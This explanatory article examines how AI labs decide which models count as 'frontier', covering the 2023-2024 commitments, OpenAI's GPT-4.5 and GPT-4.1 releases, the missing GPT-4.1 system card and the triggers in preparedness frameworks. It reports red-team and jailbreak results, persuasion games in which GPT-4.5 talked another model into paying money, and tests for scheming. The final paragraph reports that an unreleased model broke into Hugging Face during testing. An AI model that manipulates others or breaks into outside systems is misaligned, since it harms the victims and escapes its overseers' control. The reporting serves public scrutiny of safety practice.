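# How AI labs decide which new models are "frontier", and why that label and their hallucination figures are hard to check

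## What counts as a frontier model: definitions up to 2024

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most advanced level of its day. The term became common in policy writing in 2023, and companies, governments and researchers have since defined it in conflicting ways. There was still no single agreed definition in November 2026, according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, a white paper by Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

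The disagreement affects which models developers have promised to test. In 2023 and 2024, the leading AI developers promised governments that they would test their most advanced models for severe risks and publish at least part of what they found. Most of those promises cover only frontier models. A developer that classifies a new model as frontier has therefore committed to testing it and publishing a report, but may have to do neither if it classifies the model as non-frontier. Developers make this classification themselves because no one else was given that role under the promises.

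The report is usually a system card, which some developers call a "model card". The developer publishes it with a model to describe the model's safety tests and some of its limits. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to a court case that never took place. Developers often announce that a new model hallucinates less than the last one. The meaning of a hallucination rate depends on whether the developer counts answers, attempts or single claims. An outsider who wants to check the figure will look first in the system card, if the developer has published one.

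### From a policy paper to the Seoul summit

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued for regulating the most advanced models. The twenty-four researchers came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" grave enough to put public safety at serious risk. A foundation model is one that learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The dangers included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A program that only searches for toxic compounds falls outside the definition, however dangerous, because it is narrow; the researchers thought more targeted rules would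 suit it better.

The word "could" matters because many of the safeguards the authors proposed have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. In their view, no model then on the market had shown capabilities this severe, so the class began with candidates but no confirmed members. The authors conceded that their wording was too imprecise for use in regulation. Some of them preferred an approach that would cover any development aimed at new and broad capabilities, for instance models with more training compute than any system already deployed. Under that approach, nobody would have to judge a model's danger first. The paper was a non-binding proposal.

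The first promises followed within weeks, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies on 21 July 2023. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The full text, reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, first limits any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

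For models within that scope, the companies promised red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company try to make a model do harm. The testers were to examine biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, a model's use of tools and control of physical systems, its ability to copy itself, and bias. The companies also promised a public report, similar to a system card, on every significant new release within scope, covering its safety evaluations, serious limitations and adversarial testing results. General promises, such as sharing information with governments, did not depend on any particular model.

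Three days later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the scope clause excluded any system only as capable as GPT-4, and seemingly narrower systems too. The commitments would therefore not require a company to red-team or report on a new model exactly as capable as GPT-4. CNAS (2023) still considered the models within scope an important category to regulate.

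The September version of the list, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead applies the model-specific promises to generative models that are more powerful overall than the signing company's own most advanced model. The duties are nearly the same as in July. The change was presumably meant to cover companies with no model near GPT-4, since the July wording would have required nothing of them. It also means that a company far behind the leaders takes on duties for new models that are better only than its own earlier ones.

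The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit founded in 2023 that collects fees from its members, uses its definition to help decide which companies may join. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", based on either conventional performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The definition creates no duty to test a release. The Forum deliberately made it broader than the current state of the art to include more companies with something to contribute.

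On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a further set of promises from sixteen organisations. All seven of the July 2023 companies signed, along with Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do many kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

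The word "match" widens the definition. A model equal to GPT-4, which the July 2023 wording excluded, would have counted as frontier under this one for as long as GPT-4 was among the most advanced models. Signatories also took on more duties. They undertook to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training; to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable; to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France; and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. A sentence near the end limits all these undertakings to frontier models and systems.

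### Four kinds of test

These definitions use four different criteria to decide whether a model is frontier: its capability relative to other models, its dangerous capabilities, its training compute, or the developer's own judgement. Ravindran and colleagues sort the definitions in much the same way, but they have no category for the developer's judgement, and they add a group of critics who reject the term as hype, arguing that talk of frontier AI draws attention away from harms already happening and towards hypothetical ones. This section leaves out that objection because it concerns whether the category is worth having and doesn't help to sort models.

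**Relative capability** is the test in both White House lists, the Forum's rule and the Seoul text. In principle, anybody with access to the new model and its rivals can apply it, but only once the new model exists. To repeat the developer's comparison, an outsider would need to know which benchmarks the developer used, which versions of the rival models, in what settings and on what date, and how the developer combined the results into one verdict. The last is the hardest, because if one model is better at programming and another at biology, "overall more powerful" has no clear meaning until somebody assigns weights, and none of the four texts includes any. The developer also has to decide before release, when outsiders usually cannot run the model.

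*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) shows how loosely people use the relative test. It defines frontier models simply as the most capable foundation models and gives eight examples for March 2025, one each from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. At most one of the eight could have been ahead of all the others then. The list is reasonable as a set of models near the top, but a developer that read the July 2023 clause strictly could have excluded most of them on a given day.

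A test of **dangerous capability** measures what regulators care about, but Anderljung and colleagues admit that it is circular, because somebody has to assess how dangerous a model is likely to be before knowing whether the rules requiring that assessment apply to it. Before training, the assessment can only be a forecast, and they knew of no rigorous method for making one. After training, the developer can measure the model's capabilities, as can outside experts to whom the developer gives access. Outsiders with access only to the public product would struggle to do the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers may keep certain dangerous systems in-house or give versions with fewer guardrails only to selected customers, and that they already withhold details of the chemical, biological and nuclear threats they test for, to avoid helping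 attackers. To repeat the test, an outsider would need the test material, the pass mark and access to the model in the form that the developer tested.

**Training compute** is by far the easiest criterion to apply. Bommasani and colleagues describe a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and places heavier duties on whoever exceeds it. The 2023 paper gave 10^26 FLOP as an example and estimated that this much compute would cost nearly $100 million or more at the time. Developers plan their training runs carefully, so they can apply the test before training starts. The number is objective, and a company that can pay for such a run can presumably also afford to comply.

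There are substantial objections to a compute threshold. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations each year, so models below a fixed threshold grow steadily more capable. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the threshold could fall by formula as algorithms improve, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. They also saw that another party could take an openly released model from just below the threshold and train it past that point. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by capability instead of compute, because capability is more directly related to risk. To repeat a compute test, an outsider needs the number of operations and the rule for counting them, but can only estimate the number unless the developer discloses it. None of the commitments of 2023 and 2024 used a compute test. Its main use came later, in the laws of California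 and the European Union.

None of the four texts lists **the developer's own judgement** as a criterion, but each depends on it wherever the wording gives no further guidance, and that point comes early. A developer can exercise this judgement at any time from the first plan to the day of release, and can change its mind. There is some case for allowing this discretion, because the people who hold the information needed to tell a trivial difference between models from a dangerous one work for the developer. Anderljung and colleagues point out that this information may be sensitive and hard to interpret, and that a model with less compute and less data than its rival may still be riskier if it uses a new algorithm.

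An outsider cannot repeat a developer's judgement without knowing which models the developer compared, what evidence it used, and who decided. The commitments do not require developers to publish any of this. The Seoul text comes closest, because its signatories promise to be transparent with the public about how they carry out their undertakings, with exceptions for security and sensitive commercial information. But those undertakings concern frontier models, and do not include explaining why a model is not one.

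### How the line moves

The relative tests can classify the same model differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that everyone agreed on one benchmark. The best of the models that have been widely available for more than a year scores 60. A laboratory's own flagship from last summer scores 70, and a rival's model from October scores 80. In January the laboratory releases a new flagship that scores 85, and in February it releases a cheaper model that scores 75. The new flagship passes every version of the test, but the cheaper model passes some and fails others.

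| Text | What the sibling has to beat or match | Result at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 85, the best released model anywhere | Outside |
| White House commitments, September 2023 | 85, the laboratory's own best model | Outside |
| Frontier Model Forum rule | 60, the best of the models on the market for a year | Inside |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "The most advanced models": 85, or 80 if the rival's model counts | Outside, unless the group stretches down to 75 |

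The order in which a laboratory releases its models also affects which ones count as frontier. If the laboratory had finished and released the sibling before it built the flagship, the September 2023 yardstick would have been 70, and the sibling would have counted as frontier. It would then have come with red-teaming and a public report, even though its abilities and risks would have been the same.

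A model can also qualify under the July White House list but not the September one. The July examples refer to released models, while the September clause refers to the most advanced model that the company has *produced*. Suppose a company releases a model that scores 86, higher than anything else on the market, but keeps one that scores 90 in-house. The released model meets the July test but, on a literal reading, fails the September one.

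A model can lose frontier status as newer models come out. If a competitor releases a model scoring 88 in April, the January flagship no longer matches the best model available. On a strict reading of the Seoul wording, it has then left the class after three months, although the public is still using it and the commitments refer to assessing risks across a model's whole life. Under the Forum's rule, the flagship keeps its status until the following April, when the competitor's model has been on the market for twelve months. The sibling loses its status sooner, in October, when the rival's 80-point model has been out for a year. That is eight months after the sibling's own release, and the model itself has not changed. Brundage and colleagues use a similar moving window in their 2026 definition, which includes systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general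 benchmarks.

The July 2023 clause leaves it unclear whether the threshold changes over time. "Current" could mean current on the day of each release, in which case the clause covers only models that set a new record. It could also mean current in July 2023, and the list of named models gives that reading some support. The clause would then cover every generative model better than GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which by now includes many small and cheap ones. Most of the models that a large developer releases would be covered under the second reading but not the first.

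Brundage and colleagues argue that people understand the newest capabilities least, which is a reason to concentrate scrutiny on them. A relative definition does this automatically, because it moves as models improve and nobody has to update a threshold. But it doesn't track how dangerous a model is. A model that could help a novice make a weapon drops out of the class when someone else releases a better one, even though it can still give the same help.

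If a definition of frontier models is based on dangerous capabilities, the models it covers change for reasons that have more to do with safety. Anderljung and colleagues call the frontier a dynamic category because a model may drop out of it if society's defences improve or researchers come to understand the risks better. Better algorithms bring more models into the category, since they let more developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute.

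### What has become of these texts

The documents of 2023 and 2024 matter mainly as the origin of the idea, and their current status varies. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which covered foundation models, had been rescinded. The companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The commitments do not specify whose regulations, so it is unclear whether a Californian or European law would be enough.

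In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). Those practices are still based on the Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy for severe risks, which goes beyond what those laws require.

The Forum's membership rule still stands, and so does the Seoul definition, which Ravindran and colleagues treat as one of the main definitions in use. More organisations had signed up to the Seoul commitments by 7 February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That same month, shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reaffirmed the company's Seoul commitments.

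## Early 2025: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 are called not frontier

Later in February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest language model, and wrote in the system card that it was not a frontier model. The company deleted the statement within hours. In April, it said that GPT-4.1 was also not a frontier model, and it published no system card for that release.

### The sentence in the GPT-4.5 card

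OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a research preview, first to developers and $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro subscribers. Expectations were high because GPT-4 was nearly two years old. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, cited two former employees who said OpenAI had originally meant the model, known in-house as Orion, to be GPT-5. According to Kahn, it never showed the all-round improvement that name would have implied.

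According to the Interconnects newsletter essay *GPT-4.5*, the public saw the system card before the livestream and the launch post. OpenAI (2025) began the card's part on severe risks by stating that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM" (large language model). The company's reasons were that the model had no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, and that it scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most preparedness evaluations, the tests for severe risks that OpenAI runs under its Preparedness Framework. The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini work through a problem in writing before they answer, which GPT-4.5 does not do. Deep research is an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports.

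Kahn reported that OpenAI deleted the line hours later "for reasons unclear", and Interconnects found it missing from the updated card in the launch post. A PDF of the first version, from OpenAI's own file server, still has the sentence at the start of its fourth section. The PDF is dated 27 February 2025, but the date doesn't distinguish the two versions because OpenAI made the change that same day. The card's landing page, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, has the introduction and the risk ratings but doesn't say whether the model is frontier. OpenAI does not appear to have explained the deletion publicly.

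The sentence seemed to conflict with OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), which called the same model "at the frontier of what is possible in unsupervised learning", meaning training in which a model learns general patterns from very large amounts of data. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can be the best product of one training method and still trail models built with another. But someone at OpenAI may well have noticed the apparent conflict. Whatever the reason, the company removed the not-frontier label without replacing it, so it had not said that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model either.

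The philosopher Toby Ord objected that GPT-4.5 could hardly not be a frontier model when it was the largest model OpenAI had trained. The blogger thezvi took up the objection in *On GPT-4.5* and said it mattered because OpenAI had made safety commitments that apply only to frontier models. He asked OpenAI to state officially that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, and that any future model using more compute than the company's previous models would automatically count as one. He did not dispute the safety assessment and accepted that the release brought no new risks.

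### GPT-4.5 under the four tests

The four kinds of test that people use to define a frontier model give different answers for GPT-4.5.

| Kind of test | Evidence on GPT-4.5 | Frontier? | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Ahead of o1 on short factual questions, far behind o3-mini in mathematics | Depends on the weights | OpenAI's scores; for rivals' models, partly scores that users posted |
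| Dangerous capability | Medium risk overall; below deep research on most tests, best on persuasion | Mostly no | OpenAI's tests, with smaller outside ones |
| Training compute | OpenAI's largest model, with perhaps ten times GPT-4's compute | Yes | "Largest" is OpenAI's word; "ten times" is an outside estimate |
| Developer's judgement | "Not a frontier model", then no statement | No, then unknown | OpenAI's two versions of the card |

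The compute row has the clearest result, although its numbers are the least certain. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4.5's size or training compute. The "more than 10x" in the card refers to an improvement in computational efficiency over GPT-4, not to total compute. The estimate of ten times GPT-4's compute comes from Interconnects, which multiplied a guess of five times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by a guess of twice the training data. Interconnects rightly warned readers to allow for big errors. It also estimated that GPT-4 uses about 200 billion parameters at any one moment and GPT-4.5 about 600 billion. Training compute depends mainly on the parameters in use rather than the total, so with twice the data these figures give about six times GPT-4's compute. Outside experts cited by Kahn estimated that GPT-4.5 has four or five trillion parameters in total, against up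 to 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, which is a ratio of less than three.

The price is indirect evidence of size. Developers paid $75 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $150 per million of output, which was 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o, the model most people were using then. None of this shows whether GPT-4.5 passed a fixed threshold such as the 10^26 FLOP that Anderljung and colleagues had offered as an example. If the test is whether it was the biggest model OpenAI had released, the company's own description is enough to show that it passed.

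OpenAI's second ground, dangerous capability, holds up well when GPT-4.5 is compared with deep research. GPT-4.5 fixed 38% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set, which was about 30 percentage points less than deep research. It completed 40% of a group of tasks related to acquiring resources, such as setting up a server to run another AI model, which was 38 points less. When asked to correct faulty laboratory protocols, GPT-4.5 got 18% right and deep research got 28%.

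The gap between GPT-4.5 and o1 was much smaller. o1 led by six points on the laboratory protocols and by one point on a set of questions about hazardous biology. The two tied at 11% on a set of machine-learning competitions, and GPT-4.5 did slightly better on paid freelance programming jobs. The word "most" in the deleted sentence may still be accurate, but someone who read only that sentence would expect a wider margin.

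Persuasion is the exception. OpenAI ran a game in which one model tries to make another say a secret word without arousing suspicion, and GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time, against 24% for deep research without web access. In a second game, a model plays a con artist who tries to get money from another model that has just received $100. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of conversations, the best result of any model tested, mostly by asking for two or three dollars, though deep research obtained more money in total. OpenAI described these results as state of the art, and persuasion was then one of the four risk areas in its framework. GPT-4.5's lead in that area is difficult to reconcile with "no net-new frontier capabilities", unless the phrase left persuasion out. The games are weak evidence of how well the model persuades people, since the target in both was GPT-4o, and OpenAI wrote in the card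 that it was rethinking how to measure the risk.

Two outside testers, METR and Apollo Research, placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1. METR, which measures how long a task an AI system can complete, had an earlier version of the model for seven days and gave it even odds of finishing a task of around 30 minutes. Apollo tests whether models scheme against the people running them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated GPT-4.5 medium risk overall, which allowed the company to deploy it under its rules at the time.

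Relative capability is the least definite test of whether GPT-4.5 was frontier. In OpenAI's launch post, o3-mini beats GPT-4.5 on a mathematics competition (87.3% to 36.7%) and graduate-level science questions (79.7% to 71.4%), while GPT-4.5 leads on a general-knowledge test in many languages (85.1% to 81.1%) and on freelance programming (32.6% to 10.8%). GPT-4.5 also answered 62.5% of a set of hard factual questions correctly, compared with 47% for o1. Kahn added that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same week, appeared to be ahead on scores that users had posted to social media. GPT-4.5's rank therefore depends on whether a reader gives more weight to mathematics, where it is behind the leaders, or to breadth of knowledge, where it may be in front.

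The Frontier Model Forum's membership rule, which uses a twelve-month window, is easier to apply because it is less strict. GPT-4.5 almost certainly meets it, since it beat GPT-4o, then only nine months old, on all six academic tests in the launch post. OpenAI's card therefore said GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, even though it would count as one under the definition used by the Forum, OpenAI's own trade body.

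OpenAI had a reasonable case for its original wording. Kahn explains that reasoning models owe much of their ability to the computing power they use while answering, so training compute is no longer a reliable way to rank models. The mathematics results for o3-mini show how much a model's ability can differ from what its training compute would suggest. thezvi's proposed automatic rule would have covered GPT-4.5, but it could miss a more dangerous reasoning model that took less compute to train.

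The argument against calling GPT-4.5 "not frontier" is that people could build more capable systems on top of it. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its results were a lower bound, and that further fine-tuning (additional training of a finished model) or different software around the model could bring out more. In the launch post, it described models like GPT-4.5 as a stronger foundation for future reasoning models and agents. Interconnects noted research suggesting that reasoning training works better on bigger models. If a frontier model is one that *could* have dangerous capabilities, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed, this potential has to count when deciding whether GPT-4.5 is frontier. So although the deleted sentence fairly described the product that customers received in February, it described the underlying model poorly.

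The "not frontier" label may also have come too late. GPT-4.5's knowledge stopped in 2023, and Interconnects concluded that OpenAI had probably finished training it long before the release. Thezvi mentioned speculation that training ended in the summer of 2024, before o1 was available. If so, GPT-4.5 could have been OpenAI's most capable model when training ended but behind other models on some tests by its release. Under the Seoul commitments, developers assess risks before and during training as appropriate, so a judgement made on release day is too late for those assessments.

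OpenAI ran the tests, let outsiders run some of their own and published a long system card, so the label did not reduce disclosure in this case.

### GPT-4.1 and the missing card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and smaller versions of it to developers on 14 April 2025. It advertised better programming, closer adherence to instructions and improved handling of long inputs. It published no system card. According to AiNews' *Tests Suggest OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*, OpenAI said the model was not "frontier" and so didn't require one. In this case, the classification did determine whether the public received a safety report.

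GPT-4.1 was a substantial update. In its launch post, OpenAI claimed a record score of 72.0% on one part of Video-MME, a test of understanding long videos. The company also reported a gain of 21.4 percentage points over GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, according to Abdullahi (2025) in *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. GPT-4.5 had gained about seven points over GPT-4o on the same test. GPT-4.1 was therefore well ahead at programming, even though GPT-4.5 was the larger model and had come with a full system card seven weeks earlier.

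SplxAI, a company that sells adversarial testing of AI systems, compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing on OpenAI’s newest model release*, its researchers built a chatbot that posed as a financial adviser and gave it eleven security directives, on matters such as leaking data and producing harmful content. They had written the instructions for GPT-4o and used the same ones for GPT-4.1. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

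OpenAI had warned developers that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit instructions. SplxAI tried adding the company's recommendations to its existing instructions, but this did not help and sometimes raised the error rate. Rewriting the instructions from scratch worked better, but it took the team four to five hours and produced nearly 1,400 words. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, said that telling the model what to do is easy, but listing everything else it must not do is very hard. A business without security specialists would probably keep its old instructions when it switched models.

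SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, and its test used only one imaginary financial adviser. The result is also little evidence about severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, which OpenAI's framework is meant to address. But it does show a problem with using the frontier label to decide which models get system cards. The GPT-4.5 card covered severe risks and also ordinary failures, such as giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), mishandling conflicting instructions, social bias and false statements. When OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 needed no card, customers lost the information about ordinary failures too, even though models that aren't frontier can have them.

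Jurinčić also expected GPT-4.1 to be widely used. OpenAI kept comparing it with GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses, and presented it as a sort of successor, so he thought many businesses would switch and that OpenAI should have known this. He was partly right. A month later, Abdullahi reports, OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini as the default, including for free users.

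OpenAI had just revised its Preparedness Framework, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, thought the new version backed away from a commitment to test fine-tuned models. He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and he thought dropping a commitment was better than keeping it and ignoring it. But he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed away. His complaint could be valid even if OpenAI was right about the risks of GPT-4.1. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI had published safety reports for earlier fine-tuned models, so not publishing one for GPT-4.1 was a change of practice, whatever the formal rules required.

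### OpenAI's replies

When CyberScoop asked OpenAI to clarify its policy, a spokesperson pointed to two existing texts. One was a passage in the revised framework, which applies to deployments that have "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and whose risks the company has not already dealt with. OpenAI judges whether a chance is plausible, and it did not publish its judgement for GPT-4.1 or any test results behind it.

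The other text was the scope clause from the July 2023 voluntary commitments. CyberScoop presented it as a statement about where OpenAI concentrates its testing resources. In the original, the clause only limits what the companies promised, and they are free to test and report on more.

The clause supports OpenAI's position only if the "current industry frontier" moves with each new release. If the frontier were fixed at July 2023, OpenAI would have been committed to publishing a report on GPT-4.1, which was plainly better than the models of that time. By citing the clause, OpenAI in effect adopted the moving reading, which is probably the more natural one.

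In May 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a more direct answer on X. He wrote that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound or video) and did not surpass o3, OpenAI's most capable reasoning model at the time. This was a real reason, because if a company has already examined a stronger model and found its risks acceptable, a weaker one that works the same way is unlikely to be the first to help someone make a weapon.

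But Heidecke named no benchmark on which GPT-4.1 would have had to beat o3, and no margin by which it had fallen short. "Surpass" is also stricter than the condition OpenAI had accepted in Seoul, where a model counts if it *matches* the most advanced ones. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1, so on the day developers got GPT-4.1, they could not check the company's findings in a card for o3.

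The reason also doesn't explain why OpenAI treated its two models so differently. GPT-4.5 also trailed the company's reasoning models, and OpenAI had at first said that it was not frontier on much the same grounds, yet it received a system card with tests in all four risk areas. OpenAI has not said what made the difference. It could have been the size of GPT-4.5, the publicity around it, the fact that GPT-4.1 initially went only to developers, or a change of policy between February and April.

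### The Safety Evaluations Hub

On 14 May 2025, the day GPT-4.1 became available in ChatGPT, OpenAI launched a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub with test results for many of its models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the company promised to update the page periodically, whereas a system card describes a model only at launch. The hub covered requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, and how models handle conflicting instructions from different people.

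These were the first official safety results for GPT-4.1, and they came a month after its release. Abdullahi lists the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The model scored 0.99 for avoiding unsafe answers to plainly harmful requests and 0.96 for resisting jailbreaks written by people. On StrongReject, an academic collection of jailbreak techniques, it scored 0.23, at the bottom of the 0.23 to 0.85 range that eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is ‘Making AI Models More Secure’* (2025) reports for OpenAI's models.

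In the February card, OpenAI reported StrongReject scores of 0.37 for GPT-4o and 0.34 for GPT-4.5, counting only the most effective tenth of the techniques for each prompt. The hub may have used slightly different settings, so the exact difference is uncertain. But the direction matches SplxAI's finding, reached by another method, that GPT-4.1 was easier to misuse than the model it was meant to replace. A system card in April would presumably have included GPT-4.1's StrongReject score, and businesses could have seen it before they switched.

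The hub could not fully replace the missing system card. Its four subjects did not include severe risks, so it had no GPT-4.1 results on biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy. OpenAI called the hub a "snapshot" showing a "subset" of its evaluations and advised readers to consult the system cards for more detail, but GPT-4.1 had no card. Engadget also noted that OpenAI both ran the tests and chose which results to share, so readers could not be sure of seeing every problem it found.

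OpenAI still listed the hub among its transparency measures in a document from October 2025. An undated personal tutorial, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, describes a newer set of harmful-content tests called Production Benchmarks and a revised version of one factual test. Neither appears in the press reports from May 2025, which suggests that OpenAI updated the hub at least once after launching it.

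By late summer 2026, OpenAI's main safety page was directing readers to a separate "deployment safety hub", according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to web pages. That newer site, *Deployment safety*, was active in November 2026 and listed system cards for the GPT-6 generation and an update dated 29 October. It is unclear whether OpenAI still maintains the 2025 hub, but its current safety reporting has evidently moved to the newer site.

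The new site also includes short additions to existing cards. For example, OpenAI reported on GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the card for its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. It could have covered GPT-4.1 the same way, by adding a few pages to the GPT-4o card, without having to decide whether the model was frontier.

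## The rules labs wrote for deciding which models to test in full

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it judged that its own rules did not require one. Other large developers have similar rules. Each company's policy on severe risks contains a trigger, a condition that a new model must meet before the company runs the full set of risk tests on it. Most triggers depend on words such as "frontier", "plausible" or "significantly", with no numbers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind started with numbers but later dropped them.

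### OpenAI's trigger: a plausible chance

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated 15 April 2025, one day after GPT-4.1 reached developers. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice with basic training make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by enabling an expert to develop a dangerous new pathogen.

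The general rule is the one that OpenAI cited when CyberScoop asked about GPT-4.1: the framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, if an existing Safeguards Report does not already address the risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that matches each way a model could cause severe harm with the protections against it. Both conditions have to hold. A model too weak to approach a threshold is outside the rules, but so is a model that clearly crosses one, provided that OpenAI has already written up safeguards that fit. OpenAI lists four examples of deployments that the rules cover:

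- every frontier model that it plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3;
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by taking actions itself) that substantially advances the capability frontier, including important ones used only inside the company;
- any significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the model), if the change makes the earlier reports out of date;
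- incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The scope section gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but doesn't define the term or say how much less capable a model can be and still count. The first item on the list could therefore mean two things. "Frontier" may name a separate class, such as the most capable models of the day, which would need a definition. Or it may mean any model with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, in which case the item adds nothing to the general rule. On the second reading, OpenAI could not justify skipping the tests by calling a model "not frontier", because that would only restate its judgement that the model had no plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

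The general rule is also circular, because OpenAI has to estimate how close a model comes to a threshold before it decides whether to run the tests. Anderljung and colleagues had admitted that danger-based definitions have this problem. OpenAI could avoid it by giving every new model a short automated test, then fully testing any model that scored above a fixed mark. It has suitable automated tests, but OpenAI promises in its framework to run them only on models that are already covered.

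The word "unexpectedly" creates a smaller gap. If OpenAI expects a distilled model to improve a great deal and it does, the fourth example doesn't literally apply, although the general rule still might.

Even a covered model may not get the most thorough tests. OpenAI runs its automated evaluations on every covered model and compiles the results into a Capabilities Report. It does "deep dives" only when it wants more evidence. These can include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators only if it considers deeper testing warranted and "when available and feasible".

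### Who decides at OpenAI

For a covered model, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the Capabilities Report and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group itself makes the final decision. But it does so only in cases that somebody has recognised as ambiguous, and the scope section does not assign anyone to look for them. If the team behind a release considers it plainly out of scope, the group may never discuss it.

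The public would probably not hear about such a decision. OpenAI promises to publish its results for "major deployments", another term the framework leaves undefined. It also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, but only employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. An outsider who finds no published results for a model cannot tell whether OpenAI tested it and found nothing worrying, decided it was out of scope, or never considered the question.

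The current role of these bodies is somewhat uncertain. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The company wrote that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This is weaker than the 2025 framework, under which every covered model's Capabilities Report goes to the group, though "may" could simply mean that routine cases don't need the group's attention.

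### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two causes. OpenAI had concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and during testing an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

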